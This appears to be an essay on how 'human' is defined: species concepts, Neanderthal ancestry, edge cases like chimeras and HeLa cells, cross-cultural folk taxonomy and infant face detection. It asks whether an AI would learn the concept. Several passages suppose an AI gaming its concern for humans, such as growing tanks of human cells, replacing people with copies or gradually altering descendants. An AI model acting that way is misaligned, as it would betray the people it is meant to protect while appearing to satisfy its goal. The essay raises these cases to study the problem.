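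As with other species, no particular trait is required for being human. Some people are born without legs or never learn to speak, and they are still human. The encyclopedia's entry on *Human Nature* rejects even the common idea that all humans must share some genetic property. The ability to use language might separate humans from other animals on Earth, but it can't be a requirement for being human, and creatures elsewhere might have it too.

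David Hull, a philosopher of biology, raised a further difficulty in 1965 when he argued that essences need sharp boundaries, but new species nearly always form gradually. No generation of non-human parents had the first human children. The philosopher Elliott Sober added that biologists no longer have any use for essences. Essentialists had explained variation within a species as interference with normal development. Geneticists explain it by how common different genes are in a population and by the forces that change those frequencies, without treating any one form as normal.

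A learner can recognise human beings without relying on an essence, as biologists do. But when it meets an unusual case, it has no defining property to check, as a chemist does when identifying an element by its number of protons.

### What could take the place of an essence

Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is an individual, a single historical thing made up of organisms, much as a body is made up of cells. They reasoned that natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on, so the generations of an evolving species must be causally connected. On this view, a species cannot begin again somewhere else, unlike gold, which can form anywhere in the universe. A creature on a distant planet that matched us gene for gene would not be human, just as a boy who looks exactly like your son is not a member of your family. Brigandt's *Biological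 species* describes this as still the dominant position, at least among biologists. It suits *Homo sapiens* especially well, because people are connected by communication and mutual recognition as well as by having children together.

Other philosophers, including Samir Okasha, keep the word "essence" but apply it to relations, such as descent from a particular ancestor. For humans, the main requirement would be having human parents. A strict requirement of sexual reproduction would exclude a cloned child, which few people would accept. Hull suggested that even an organism built by scientists would also belong to the species if it had offspring with ordinary humans. The weakness of relational accounts is that descent alone does not explain why people have the traits they do. Okasha accepts this and drops the requirement that an essence explain anything.

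Richard Boyd's theory of *homeostatic property clusters* defines a species primarily by the similarity of its members. They share many properties, none of them required, and certain mechanisms keep these properties together. In humans, the mechanisms include interbreeding, shared patterns of development and similar environments. Of these accounts, Boyd's is the closest to natural abstraction, because it explains why studying some people lets us predict what others are like.

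One objection to Boyd is that species also contain lasting differences, such as those between the sexes or between stages of life. A newborn baby can do fewer of the things that adult humans do than an adult chimpanzee can. We still count the baby as human, because its parents and what it will normally grow into matter more than how closely it resembles an adult. The mechanisms also vary across places and centuries, so something must make them the mechanisms of one species. Most biologists would say that common descent does this, but Boyd treats similarity as decisive.

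In *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, the philosopher Michael Devitt (2021) defends something closer to the traditional view. He argues that the essence of a species is at least partly an intrinsic, mostly genetic property of its members. He points out that descent cannot by itself explain a zebra's stripes, since something inside the embryo has to produce them. Explaining species membership by descent also seems to lead to a regress. If someone is human because her parents were, we can ask what made her parents human, and Devitt thinks the answer must eventually include something inside the organisms.

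His critics reply that the mechanism that produces a zebra's stripes also exists in cats, and that some zebras lack it. They also cite *ring species*, in which populations form a ring and neighbours can interbreed but the most distant populations cannot. An animal in the ring could have had the reproductive mechanism of a different population and still have belonged to the species, but it could not have belonged if it had come from a separate lineage.

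Devitt answers that philosophers have confused the question of what makes a group of organisms a species with the question of what makes an animal a dog. Biologists' definitions of "species" answer the first, but he thinks they do not answer the second. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* accepts that the questions are different, but argues that the anti-essentialist view does not depend on confusing them. Devitt is surely right that people's genes help to explain their traits. But to show that humans have an intrinsic essence, he would need a property that every human has, and the variation between people makes it doubtful that there is one.

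### Hull's challenge and Machery's answer

Hull applied the case against essences to people in *On Human Nature* (1986). Evolution by natural selection requires variation, so humans must vary like any other species. If everyone alive happened to share a set of traits, this would be largely an evolutionary accident, and so any ethics based on those traits would be based on an accident. Hull asked why people should have to be essentially the same to have human rights. His question also applies to inherited care, because an AI that cared about people for their typical traits might care less about anyone who lacked some of them.

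The philosopher Edouard Machery accepts that Hull's arguments refute the essentialist notion of human nature, which he suspects comes from people's intuitive beliefs about living things. But *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery 2008) defends another notion, which he calls *nomological*. On this account, human nature is the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of their species' evolution, such as walking on two legs, being able to speak and being startled by unexpected noises. Some humans may lack these properties, other animals may have them, and they may change over time. They are not a standard that people should meet, so lacking them doesn't mean that something is wrong with a person. Machery compares describing human nature to writing the entry for a bird in a field guide.

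A trait that people share counts only if it evolved from an earlier trait. Shame counts, since it is probably a modified form of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes. The belief that water is wet doesn't count, because each person learns it from experience, even though nearly everyone holds it and nobody could hold it without senses that evolved.

Machery considers the objection that his notion is human nature in name only, because it neither defines humans nor distinguishes them from other animals. He replies that we still learn from it that humans are an important class for biology and that culture alone cannot explain some of their common traits. He also leaves out traits that differ between men and women, because he wants a term for what people share. Others define human nature differently. According to a comparison published by the British Society for the Philosophy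 of Science, Cecilia Heyes allows some traits that people learn from one another but counts only underlying mechanisms, while Grant Ramsey includes all the patterns in how human lives develop.

Machery's answer shows that there is something general to learn about people, but by design it does not determine who is human. An AI could know very well what humans are generally like and still need some other way to decide who is human.

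### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Biologists have more than twenty definitions of a species, and how we classify our extinct relatives depends heavily on which one we choose. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Researchers discovered the Denisovans, a related population, by sequencing DNA from a finger bone. Estimates of when these groups separated from our lineage range from about 450,000 to 800,000 years ago, according to *An Archaic Reference-Free Method to Jointly Infer Neanderthal and Denisovan Introgressed Segments*.

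The same paper reports that people of non-African origin have about 2 to 3 per cent Neanderthal DNA, compared with about 0.2 per cent in some African populations. Papuans also have 3 to 4 per cent Denisovan ancestry. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* gives a lower figure for most non-Africans, about 1 to 2 per cent for Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA combined. In the 2,679 people from India it studied, such DNA averaged 2.07 per cent of the genome the researchers could analyse.

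Genes also moved in the other direction. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* finds that a group related to early modern humans contributed DNA to Neanderthals about 200,000 years ago. *Hypothesis*, a paper on Neanderthal origins, puts the contribution at about 5 per cent of Neanderthal ancestry.

The biological species concept defines a species as a group whose members can interbreed and produce fertile offspring. Some children of humans and Neanderthals must have been fertile, because people alive today are descended from them. On a simple reading, then, the two groups were one species. Those who prefer to separate them can reply that occasional mixing is not enough, and that the populations remained distinct for hundreds of thousands of years. The answer then depends on how much interbreeding is required, and there is no obvious threshold.

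The phylogenetic concept, which defines a species by its unique ancestry, gives more support to treating them as separate species. Most Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA comes from a shared population, which *Hypothesis* estimates split from our ancestors about 694,000 to 825,000 years ago. But in the family tree based on mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, Neanderthals are closer to us than to Denisovans. In that tree, Neanderthals split from modern humans only about 387,000 to 495,000 years ago, and Denisovans at least 800,000 years ago. Neanderthals probably acquired this mitochondrial DNA when they later mixed with relatives of modern humans.

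A third approach, the ecological concept, defines a species as a group that occupies its own niche. Applying it would require detailed evidence about how each population lived, but we know very little about the daily lives of Denisovans.

More DNA could improve the dates, but neither DNA nor ordinary language can settle which definition of "human" to use. The word sometimes includes older species of *Homo*, sometimes only *Homo sapiens*, and sometimes only people who used symbols and complex tools, a way of life that was probably fully established by about 50,000 years ago. The human writing used to train a model will include all these uses.

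### Embryos, twins, chimeras and cells

Even if everybody agreed about the species, people would still dispute which living things are human beings. Some disputes involve a *vague edge*, where people agree about what makes something human but there is no exact point at which it starts or stops. Others require a choice between *centres*, which are ideas of what makes something human that all include ordinary adults but differ on the disputed case.

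A human embryo belongs to the human lineage from the start. The point at which it becomes an individual organism is vague, because fertilisation takes about a day and an embryo can split into identical twins for about two weeks afterwards. But most disagreement about embryos is over which property is central to being a human being. Someone who thinks human descent is enough will include the embryo, while someone who thinks a human being must be able to feel or think will not. Learning more about the biology of fertilisation would not resolve their disagreement.

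Conjoined twins are clearly human, but it can be hard to say how many human beings there are. When two heads share one trunk, counting bodies gives one and counting minds gives two. Nearly everyone says two, which shows that people count human beings by their minds in such cases. The boundary between one and two is vague, because cases range from these twins to ones where one twin is little more than extra limbs attached to the other. An AI that counted bodies would recognise all the tissue as human but give two people one person's share of its concern.

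Human-animal chimeras contain cells from both humans and other animals. Researchers have produced mice with human immune cells and have grown human cells in pig embryos. The proportion of human cells could in principle be anything from almost none to almost all, so the category "human being" has a vague boundary. But the kind of cell matters at least as much as the number. Most people would be far more troubled by a pig with a largely human brain than by one with a human liver, even if the liver contained more human cells. How we classify chimeras therefore depends on whether we define "human being" mainly by tissue or by mind.

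Brain organoids are small pieces of neural tissue grown from human stem cells, usually no more than a few millimetres across. They have human DNA and come from a human donor, but they are not whole organisms. It is uncontroversial that they are human tissue. The dispute is about whether one could ever become a being whose experiences matter, which is again mainly a choice between centres. If organoids became much larger and more complex, the point at which experience began would also be vague.

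HeLa cells descend from a tumour that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, in 1951. They are still dividing in laboratories around the world. Their DNA is mostly human, though they have many extra chromosomes. They have been reproducing on their own for so long that the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed in 1991 to classify them as a new species. Almost nobody thinks that a dish of these cells is a human being. But an AI that identified humans by their DNA might count them as human, and it could then easily satisfy its concern for "humans" by growing tanks of cells.

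### The missing intermediates

Despite these difficulties, a learner that studied the species alive today would have little trouble picking out humans. Our closest living relatives are chimpanzees and bonobos, whose lineage separated from ours roughly six or seven million years ago, and every population in between is extinct. If all those populations had survived, they might form a nearly continuous series from us back to the common ancestor and forward again to chimpanzees, and different learners could easily divide it in different places.

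Hull doubted that clusters of similar traits could define a species. Taxonomists who had tried to group organisms only by their similarities found they could do so in indefinitely many ways. This is a serious problem for closely related species, but a much smaller one for living humans, because almost any reasonable comparison of anatomy or genes separates people from chimpanzees. A mind very different from ours could use this gap to identify humans. But the gap exists because our closer relatives died out, and nothing in biology prevents something from filling it again.

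A sufficiently capable AI could create borderline cases of "human" by altering human embryos, giving animals human brain tissue, or recreating Neanderthals from their sequenced genomes. Such cases, like the nearly fair coins in the earlier example, cause little trouble only while they are rare. Brigandt notes that efforts to bring back extinct species have already led philosophers to ask under what conditions a species persists.

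If an AI could build copies of humans or alter our descendants, the accounts of species would give us very different protection. If being human depended on descent, an AI could not satisfy its concern for humans by replacing everybody with copies built from scratch, unless the copies first had children with ordinary people. But it could alter each generation slightly until our descendants were nothing like us, and still count them all as human. A concept based on similarity would exclude those descendants but might accept the copies.

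Requiring both descent and similarity would avoid the worst of these outcomes and is probably closer to what most people want. But nearly everyone an AI could learn about during training has human parents and closely resembles other humans. Its data would therefore give it little reason to prefer one requirement to the other, or to insist on both, apart from what people have written about clones, replacements and other imaginary cases.

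## How people across cultures classify living things

Anthropologists who compare how different peoples classify plants and animals have found strong agreement about kinds such as robins and oaks, and much less about broader groups such as trees and fish. Language models may agree about what things are alike because they have read the same texts, but copying is much less likely to explain why hunters in New Guinea and zoologists in Europe sort birds into the same kinds. Agreement about humans is harder to study, because the people doing the classifying are human themselves.

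### Where local names match species

The zoologist Ernst Mayr collected animals in the mountains of New Guinea in 1928 and 1929. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled writing down the local name of every bird the villagers shot at his first site. They had 136 names for the 137 species he counted there, because two small green warblers shared a name. When Mayr asked by name for more of a rare kind, the villagers went out and brought it back. This is one man's memory of one place, but later counts gave similar results. Jared Diamond found in 1966 that 85 per cent of 110 bird categories used by the Fore, another New Guinea people, matched exactly one local species.

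The match is looser for other organisms. Hunn and Brown (2011), in *Linguistic Ethnobiology*, report that among the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico, 61 per cent of basic plant categories but only 44 per cent of basic animal categories matched a single species. Many of the mismatches were invertebrates, which the Tzeltal often group by genus, family or order. Agreement for animals rose to 92 per cent on an index that Hunn designed to allow for these broader groupings, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

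Folk categories have sometimes been more accurate than scientific ones. Native American elders on the Columbia Plateau, in the north-western United States, distinguished two plants that the standard botanical guide treated as one species. They considered the root of one a favourite food and left the other to the groundhogs. Laboratory analysis later showed that the plants were separate species.

These comparisons cover only the organisms in one place over a few generations. Mayr pointed out that species are easiest to tell apart under those conditions, because the intermediate forms live elsewhere or are extinct. People who agree about local birds might disagree if they had to classify every related population across a continent.

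### Berlin's ranks and the trouble with trees

The anthropologist Brent Berlin proposed that people everywhere classify living things in up to six ranks. From broadest to narrowest, these are kingdom (plant), *life form* (tree), intermediate (groups that often have no name), *generic* (oak), specific (white oak) and varietal (swamp white oak). A few generic categories divide further into the two lowest ranks. The generic rank has by far the most categories, usually several hundred each for plants and animals in traditional farming societies. According to a summary of Berlin's principles from Michigan State University, generic categories also match scientific ones best, while life forms and the ranks below the generic match them least.

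Biologists do not recognise "tree" or "fish" as natural groups. Tall woody plants evolved many times in separate lineages, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. Cecil Brown nevertheless argued that broad categories like these, which he called life forms, are universal. He compared many languages and found that they generally name birds, fish and snakes before they name two leftover groups, large animals (roughly mammals) and small ones (worms and insects).

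Randall and Hunn (1984), in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, objected that Brown had relied on dictionaries and rough translations. Randall interviewed 17 Samal people in the southern Philippines about their word *kayu*, usually translated as "tree". Most of what they listed would count as trees in English, because large, straight, woody plants are also the most useful for building houses and boats. Randall therefore looked for plants that had either the shape of a tree or useful wood, but not both. The Samal thought it ludicrous to call a banana or papaya *kayu*, and hardly any of them listed the coconut palm, although they lived on coconut plantations. But nearly half put a low, crooked mangrove among their first five examples, because it makes good firewood. "Useful wood" is therefore a better translation than "tree", though an observer who saw only typical cases would not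 notice the difference.

Schooling can also make languages look more alike than they are. Samal people who had been to school often translated *manuk-manuk* as the English "bird" before deciding which animals it covered. Several older people without schooling also included moths, and some speakers excluded chickens and ducks because they cannot fly. A survey of educated speakers could easily have missed these differences.

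The most famous exception is the cassowary, a large flightless bird that the Kalam of New Guinea do not class as a bird. Their nearest equivalent of "bird" includes bats, so one explanation is that it means "flying creature". Ralph Bulmer, who studied the Kalam in the 1960s, thought this explanation was incomplete. According to the Brazilian bird blog A Passarinhóloga's summary of his 1967 paper, the Kalam called cassowaries their brothers and cousins in the forest, and this mystical relationship kept the animal out of the class. The Kalam could see that a cassowary has a beak and lays eggs, but they gave more weight to its relationship to people. That kind of consideration could affect the category "human" far more than the category "robin".

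### Mammals in Michigan and Guatemala

Alejandro López, Scott Atran, John Coley, Douglas Medin and Edward Smith made a closer comparison in 1997 between students from rural Michigan and Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of northern Guatemala. As Atran (1998) describes in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, twelve people in each group received cards naming the local mammals. They sorted the animals they thought belonged together by nature into piles, then merged the piles until they saw no reason to continue. They then returned to the first piles and split them as far as they could. The finer the grouping two animals shared, the closer the researchers took them to be. From these results, the researchers built an average family tree for each group and compared it with the scientific one.

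Both trees agreed substantially with the scientific one and with each other, most closely at about the level of the cat family or the dog family. Later studies by the same researchers added the Menominee of Wisconsin and other animals and plants. In those studies, folk and scientific classifications correlated at about 0.75 on average at the generic level, and at about 0.5 with the higher levels included.

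Both groups also departed from science in some of the same ways. They put cats and dogs together, apparently because both families include large, fierce predators, although each family has closer relatives among the other carnivores. The opossum is the only local marsupial, but both groups put it with skunks and porcupines. Only the Itza' grouped monkeys, squirrels and raccoons together as tree-dwelling animals. The Itza' also classed bats as birds. The students knew from school that bats are mammals but placed them near rats, even though bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats.

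The researchers then asked what people would infer from these categories. If horses shared one unfamiliar property with donkeys and another with gophers, the Americans thought the second was more likely to occur in all mammals, because horses and gophers are so different. The Itza' did not reason this way about animals. When told that goats and mice had the same disease, they might suggest that bats had bitten both. Atran notes that the Itza' did use the American principle in other settings, such as deciding how to sample crops from a forest. Two groups can therefore have much the same categories and still draw different conclusions from them, and an AI that sorts people and animals as we do could also draw different conclusions about them.

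### Nature, mind or use

Berlin argues that people across cultures agree on how to classify living things because nature divides into kinds that they can all perceive. In *Ethnobiological Classification* (1992), he attributes the agreement to a largely unconscious appreciation of how plants and animals resemble one another. Atran thinks people also share an evolved way of thinking that is specific to living things, while Hunn stresses that they name and group what matters to their lives. An AI would share the natural world with us, but it would have our evolved way of thinking and practical needs only to the extent that it learned them from us. Berlin's explanation is therefore the most encouraging of the three for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

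The matches with scientific species are the best evidence for Berlin's view, because zoologists and New Guinea hunters have very different interests in birds. People also tend to make mistakes where the differences are hard to see. The Koyukon of Alaska know their birds intimately but give one name to two kinds of duck that birdwatchers also struggle to separate. Mistakes like this suggest that people classify living things largely by perceiving real differences between them.

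Atran's best evidence comes from an experiment he and his colleagues also describe in Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997), *Generic Species and Basic Levels*. They told 12 Itza' and 21 people from Michigan that every member of some category had an unfamiliar property, such as susceptibility to a disease, and asked whether all members of a broader category shared it. Both groups were fairly willing to generalise from white oaks to oaks, and much less willing to generalise from oaks to trees. The American result is surprising because, as Atran notes, Americans usually cannot tell a beech from an elm. In another study, American students on a nature walk called three quarters of the tree species they saw just "tree". If Americans generalised only from visible similarity, "tree" should have been their preferred level.

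Atran concludes that people are innately prepared to expect each kind at the level of oak to have its own hidden nature. The result shows that people's expectations go beyond what they can see. But Americans grow up with separate names for oaks and elms and with biology textbooks, and Atran accepts that names and stories help people pick out the right level. He also argues that experience alone could never produce such expectations, but that is true of any learner that generalises from a few examples, so it does not show that the bias is specific to plants and animals.

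How people use plants explains other findings better. In a comparison of plant names in Tzeltal and Tzotzil, two related Mayan languages, both had kept their common ancestor's name for 14 of 16 cultivated plants, but for only 16 of 90 wild plants of no particular importance. The Aguaruna of Peru name more than 60 varieties of manioc, their staple crop. These findings show that use strongly affects which distinctions people name and remember, but not that it decides where the distinctions lie. The Columbia Plateau elders may have separated the two roots because they ate only one of them, but the plants were different species.

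With *kayu*, by contrast, use does set the boundary, since no botanical difference explains why it includes the mangrove but not the coconut palm. The three explanations therefore fit different parts of the evidence. Nature best explains agreement about generic kinds, use has much more influence on broad groups, and shared habits of mind may explain why people expect generic kinds to have hidden natures. Hays (1982) cautioned in *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification* that explanations from use had many theoretical and practical problems to solve before anyone could test them properly. The argument has not really ended, but Stringer (2024) writes that it has receded into the background of current research, even as the languages that could provide evidence are dying out.

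### Whether people count themselves as animals

"Human" ought to be an easy generic kind, because people are far more distinct from their living relatives than most birds are. But people may not treat it as one at all. Atran claims that no culture untouched by Aristotle places humans and animals in a single basic category. We sort animals by species, he argues, because it hardly matters which particular lion might eat us. We identify people as individuals, by face, voice and gait, because it matters a great deal who shares food and who cheats. (Whether infants are born with some of these abilities is a separate question.)

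The explanation is plausible, but Atran states the claim about all cultures in a single sentence and cites no survey for it. The claim also depends on what counts as placing humans among the animals. In the Menominee origin story, people descend from a bear, and Menominee clans are named after animals. This suggests a close relationship between people and animals, but it does not necessarily mean that the Menominee classify people as animals. Even in English, "animal" includes humans in a biology lesson but usually excludes them on a "no animals" sign.

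In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey described telling American children that either people or dogs had an unfamiliar organ, then asking what else had it. Four-year-olds were more likely to say that other animals had the organ if they had learned about it in people rather than in dogs. Older children and adults did not favour people in this way. Carey inferred that young children understand animals by comparing them with humans, and only later come to see humans as one animal among many.

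Later studies found that this sequence is not universal. Norbert Ross, Medin, Coley and Atran (2003) gave a similar task to city children, rural children and Menominee children, and only the city children showed the early focus on humans. In 2010, Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Medin found that city children showed this focus at five but not at three. The researchers suggested that city children pick it up from their culture, perhaps from books and films in which animals talk and wear clothes. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran conclude more generally that findings from the usual research subjects in industrialised societies often do not hold for humanity at large.

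These experiments measure how children extend bodily properties, so they provide little evidence about who children think matters. A child may agree that people and dogs share an organ and still think of people as separate from animals. If Atran is right that most cultures separate people from animals, the everyday concept of a human is not just the concept of a biological species. The success of folk taxonomy with robins would then be much weaker evidence that an AI will share our concept of ourselves.

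### Peoples whose name means "people"

Claude Lévi-Strauss argued in *Race and History* (1952) that for many peoples humanity ends at the border of the tribe, or even of the village. His evidence included groups whose name for themselves means "the people". If their words for "human" really excluded everyone else, cultures would disagree about the most important question about the category, which is who belongs to it.

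*Inuit* is the plural of a word for "person", and the Navajo call themselves *Diné*, "the people". But a name's literal meaning does not show whom its speakers regard as human. Randall and Hunn's complaint about rough translations applies here too, because "the people" may be only approximate. Many words also have broad and narrow senses. Hunn and Brown note that the English "man" can mean any human, any male, any adult male, or a male with supposedly masculine qualities. They also observe that the most familiar member of a group often takes the group's name, as when "cat" means a house cat even to someone who knows that lions are cats. A group that calls itself "the people" could likewise be using the word in a narrow sense while knowing that outsiders are people too.

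Usage in Greenlandic and Navajo counts against the strong claim that these peoples' concept of "human" covered only themselves. The Greenlandic translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights uses *inuit* for "all human beings", and Navajo has a separate expression, roughly "five-fingered beings", for humans in general. The Greenlandic example is modern and might reflect a newer, wider meaning. But even if a language had no general word for humans, its speakers could still have the idea. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven found that Tzeltal had no single word for plants, although its speakers clearly distinguished plants from animals. To establish the strong claim for any people, researchers would need to record what speakers called strangers in ordinary conversation, and whether they denied that the strangers were human or merely that they belonged to the group. Lists of names don't include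 this information, and people can treat outsiders as less than human whatever language they speak.

In 1998 the Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argued that the words usually translated as "human being" in many Amazonian languages work more like the pronoun "we" than like the name of a species. On his account, they mark the speaker's position, so in Amazonian thought jaguars see themselves as people too. If he is right, these words are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, because what they cover depends on who uses them. An AI that learned to use "people" only in this way could apply it to other AIs and not to humans.

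## How infants pick out people

Adults learn whom to call "people" partly from their culture, so studies of adults cannot easily show what a learner would find without help. Newborns have had almost no time to learn, yet within minutes of birth they turn to follow patterns that look like faces. Evolution seems to have given them a bias toward faces. This bias may only speed up learning that any capable learner would manage, because people are so prominent in what a baby sees. But if babies could not learn the concept of a person without the bias, their success is little evidence that an AI, which starts without it, would learn the concept too.

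### Faces in the first hour

The youngest babies in these studies had a median age of nine minutes. Goren, Sarty and Wu (*Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, 1975) showed these 40 newborns a moving drawing of a face, two scrambled versions of it and a blank. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow the intact face than the other images, although none of them had seen a real face.

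Psychologists largely ignored this finding for over a decade, perhaps because other experiments had found no preference for faces at one month. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues then repeated the test with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991). The experimenter saw only the backs of the patterns, so she could not unconsciously favour one. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank head shape through 21. Most of the increase over the blank shape therefore came from having any features at all, and putting them in the right places added 8 degrees.

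Morton, Johnson and Maurer (1990) discuss a rival account on which newborns' preference for a pattern depends only on its *amplitude spectrum*. Any picture can be built from striped patterns, and the spectrum records how strong the stripes of each width and direction are, but not where they fall. On this account, a face would attract a newborn because it happens to contain the right mixture of stripes.

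Later brain recordings suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) placed electrodes on babies' scalps and showed them face-like patterns that appeared and faded in a slow rhythm. According to *Face processing in newborns*, a summary of the study, the brain's response at that rhythm was clearly stronger to upright patterns than to upside-down ones. Turning a picture upside down does not change its amplitude spectrum, so the babies' brains must have responded to something about the arrangement.

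The response seemed to come partly from regions that process faces in adults, but scalp recordings locate activity only roughly. The babies were one to four days old, so they had already seen some faces. *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth* reports that newborns' brains responded to a moving face but not to a moving arm, and that the response to social scenes was related to the babies' age in hours, so even a few hours with a parent may affect it. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) describe earlier findings for slightly older babies as mixed.

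Newborns respond to patterns much less specific than a human face. They follow a few black shapes on a white board, and later experiments found that their preference depends heavily on a pattern having more elements in its upper half than its lower half. This rule works well for finding people in a nursery, because most things there that fit it are people.

### A detector and a learner

Johnson and his colleagues also timed how long babies looked at a face and three altered versions of it. Babies of 5 weeks showed no preference, and babies of 10 weeks looked longest at the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face least. A preference present at birth was absent a month later and present again at two months, and this puzzle led to an influential theory.

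The preference for tracking faces declined during the second month, at about the age when babies start to look longer at faces in tests that time their looking. The researchers measured tracking in older babies by putting them in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to keep turning to see the pattern. If both tests measured a single ability and tracking were just the more sensitive test, two-month-olds should also have tracked faces further than other patterns.

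Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, concluded that babies have two separate mechanisms. CONSPEC, named after "conspecific" (a member of the same species), contains rough information about the structure of a face and directs a newborn's attention to anything that fits. CONLERN learns what people look like from what the baby sees, and does not affect where babies look until they are about two months old. Because CONSPEC directs the baby's attention to faces, CONLERN has plenty of them to learn from.

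Researchers had already proposed a similar theory for chicks, which also have to find a parent before they know what one looks like. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* notes that newly hatched chicks, like human babies, are drawn to face-like patterns and to things that move by themselves as animals do. The name "CONSPEC" is therefore slightly misleading, because the mechanism doesn't check whether a face belongs to the baby's own species. It leads human babies to humans and chicks to hens because those are usually the animals nearby at birth or hatching.

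On this theory, most of the content of "human" comes from learning, which gives some reason to hope that an AI could learn the same concept. But the theory does not show whether the learning would succeed if nothing directed it.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Experiments on monkeys come closer to answering this, because researchers can control what a young monkey sees. In 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported that he had raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, by having their keepers wear masks. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell human faces apart as well as monkey faces. This looks like good evidence for a built-in face detector that still works after up to two years without use.

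In a 2017 study with quite different results, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues raised three macaques without exposure to faces and scanned their brains. Macaques normally develop patches of brain tissue that respond mainly to faces. These monkeys developed patches for other categories but not for faces. They also did not look preferentially at faces in pictures, and paid more attention to hands, which were the most important part of a masked keeper because they brought the food.

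The researchers argued that monkeys look at whatever matters in their surroundings, and that what they look at shapes their brains. This view doesn't require a template for faces, because more general features of the visual system can explain why face patches usually form in the same places. In human newborns, for example, the areas that will specialise in faces already have stronger connections to the part of the brain that handles the centre of vision.

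The two studies used different tests and few animals, so their disagreement may partly reflect method. Sugita's monkeys still preferred faces after a much longer wait, which makes it less likely that the 2017 monkeys were born with a detector that faded before anyone measured where they looked, as tracking fades in human babies. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, point out that brain scans of ordinary infants will not resolve the question, because they show that responses to faces appear early but not why.

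Both studies show that experience matters a great deal. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, Sugita's monkeys could readily tell apart faces of the familiar species but had marked difficulty with the other. Even if they were born with a face detector, it was not specific to their own species. The 2017 result is better evidence for natural abstractions, because it suggests that a learner will find whatever parts of people are conspicuous in its experience. It is also a warning, because the monkeys in that study found hands rather than faces.

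### Motion, goals and helpers

Babies also recognise living things by how they move. In 2008 Francesca Simion, Lucia Regolin and Hermann Bulf showed two-day-old babies groups of moving dots. In one display, the dots marked the joints of a walking hen. The babies preferred this display to one whose dots did not move like an animal, and they preferred the hen upright to upside down. They had almost certainly never seen a hen, so they seem to have recognised something common to many walking animals, including people.

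Older infants also treat some movements as having a purpose. In a 1998 study, Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either to the same place for a different toy or to a new place for the same toy. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand grasped a different toy, which suggests that they had seen the original reach as aimed at a particular toy. They did not do this when a rod replaced the hand.

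Later studies suggest that infants do not attribute goals only to humans. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found in 2005 that five-month-olds attributed a goal to a box if it seemed to move by itself. In the same year, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. After this practice, the babies recognised the goal of someone else's reach, which babies of that age did not do without it. Infants therefore seem to start with a concept closer to "agent" than to "human", and they may understand other agents partly by acting themselves. A language model learns from descriptions of actions and has no comparable experience of using a hand.

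Infants may also judge agents by how they treat others. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that struggled to climb a hill. Another shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants do judge agents this way, they have something like an idea of good conduct before they can speak.

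The finding has not held up well. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 reached for the helper. In a related test with a box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to reproduce this result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, and later reviews list their study among the failed replications.

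ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats infant studies on a large scale, ran a much larger test. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them in the analysis. The helper was preferred by 49.34 per cent, which is no better than chance. When the characters instead pushed an object that was not an agent, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed upwards, which also did not differ reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill test is weaker than previously estimated, develops later or does not exist.

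The 2007 result is therefore no longer a good reason to believe that infants of that age prefer helpers, though other tests might still show that they do. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants a bear puppet that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. But when one of the rabbits behaved out of character in one of five episodes, the results were mixed or showed no preference. Woo and colleagues also cite pooled analyses that still find an overall preference for helpful characters when they include the failures.

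Looking is hard to interpret, however, because a longer look could mean interest, confusion or liking. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn that even very large samples do not solve this problem, and that the negative ManyBabies result could reflect the particular test, or even the pandemic, instead of a real absence of the preference. Hamlin, an author of both papers, helped to test her own finding. For now, the evidence that infants can pick out agents is much better than the evidence that they care how agents behave. The agents were also wooden shapes and rabbits, so even a solid result would not have been about humans in particular.

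### What genes can point to

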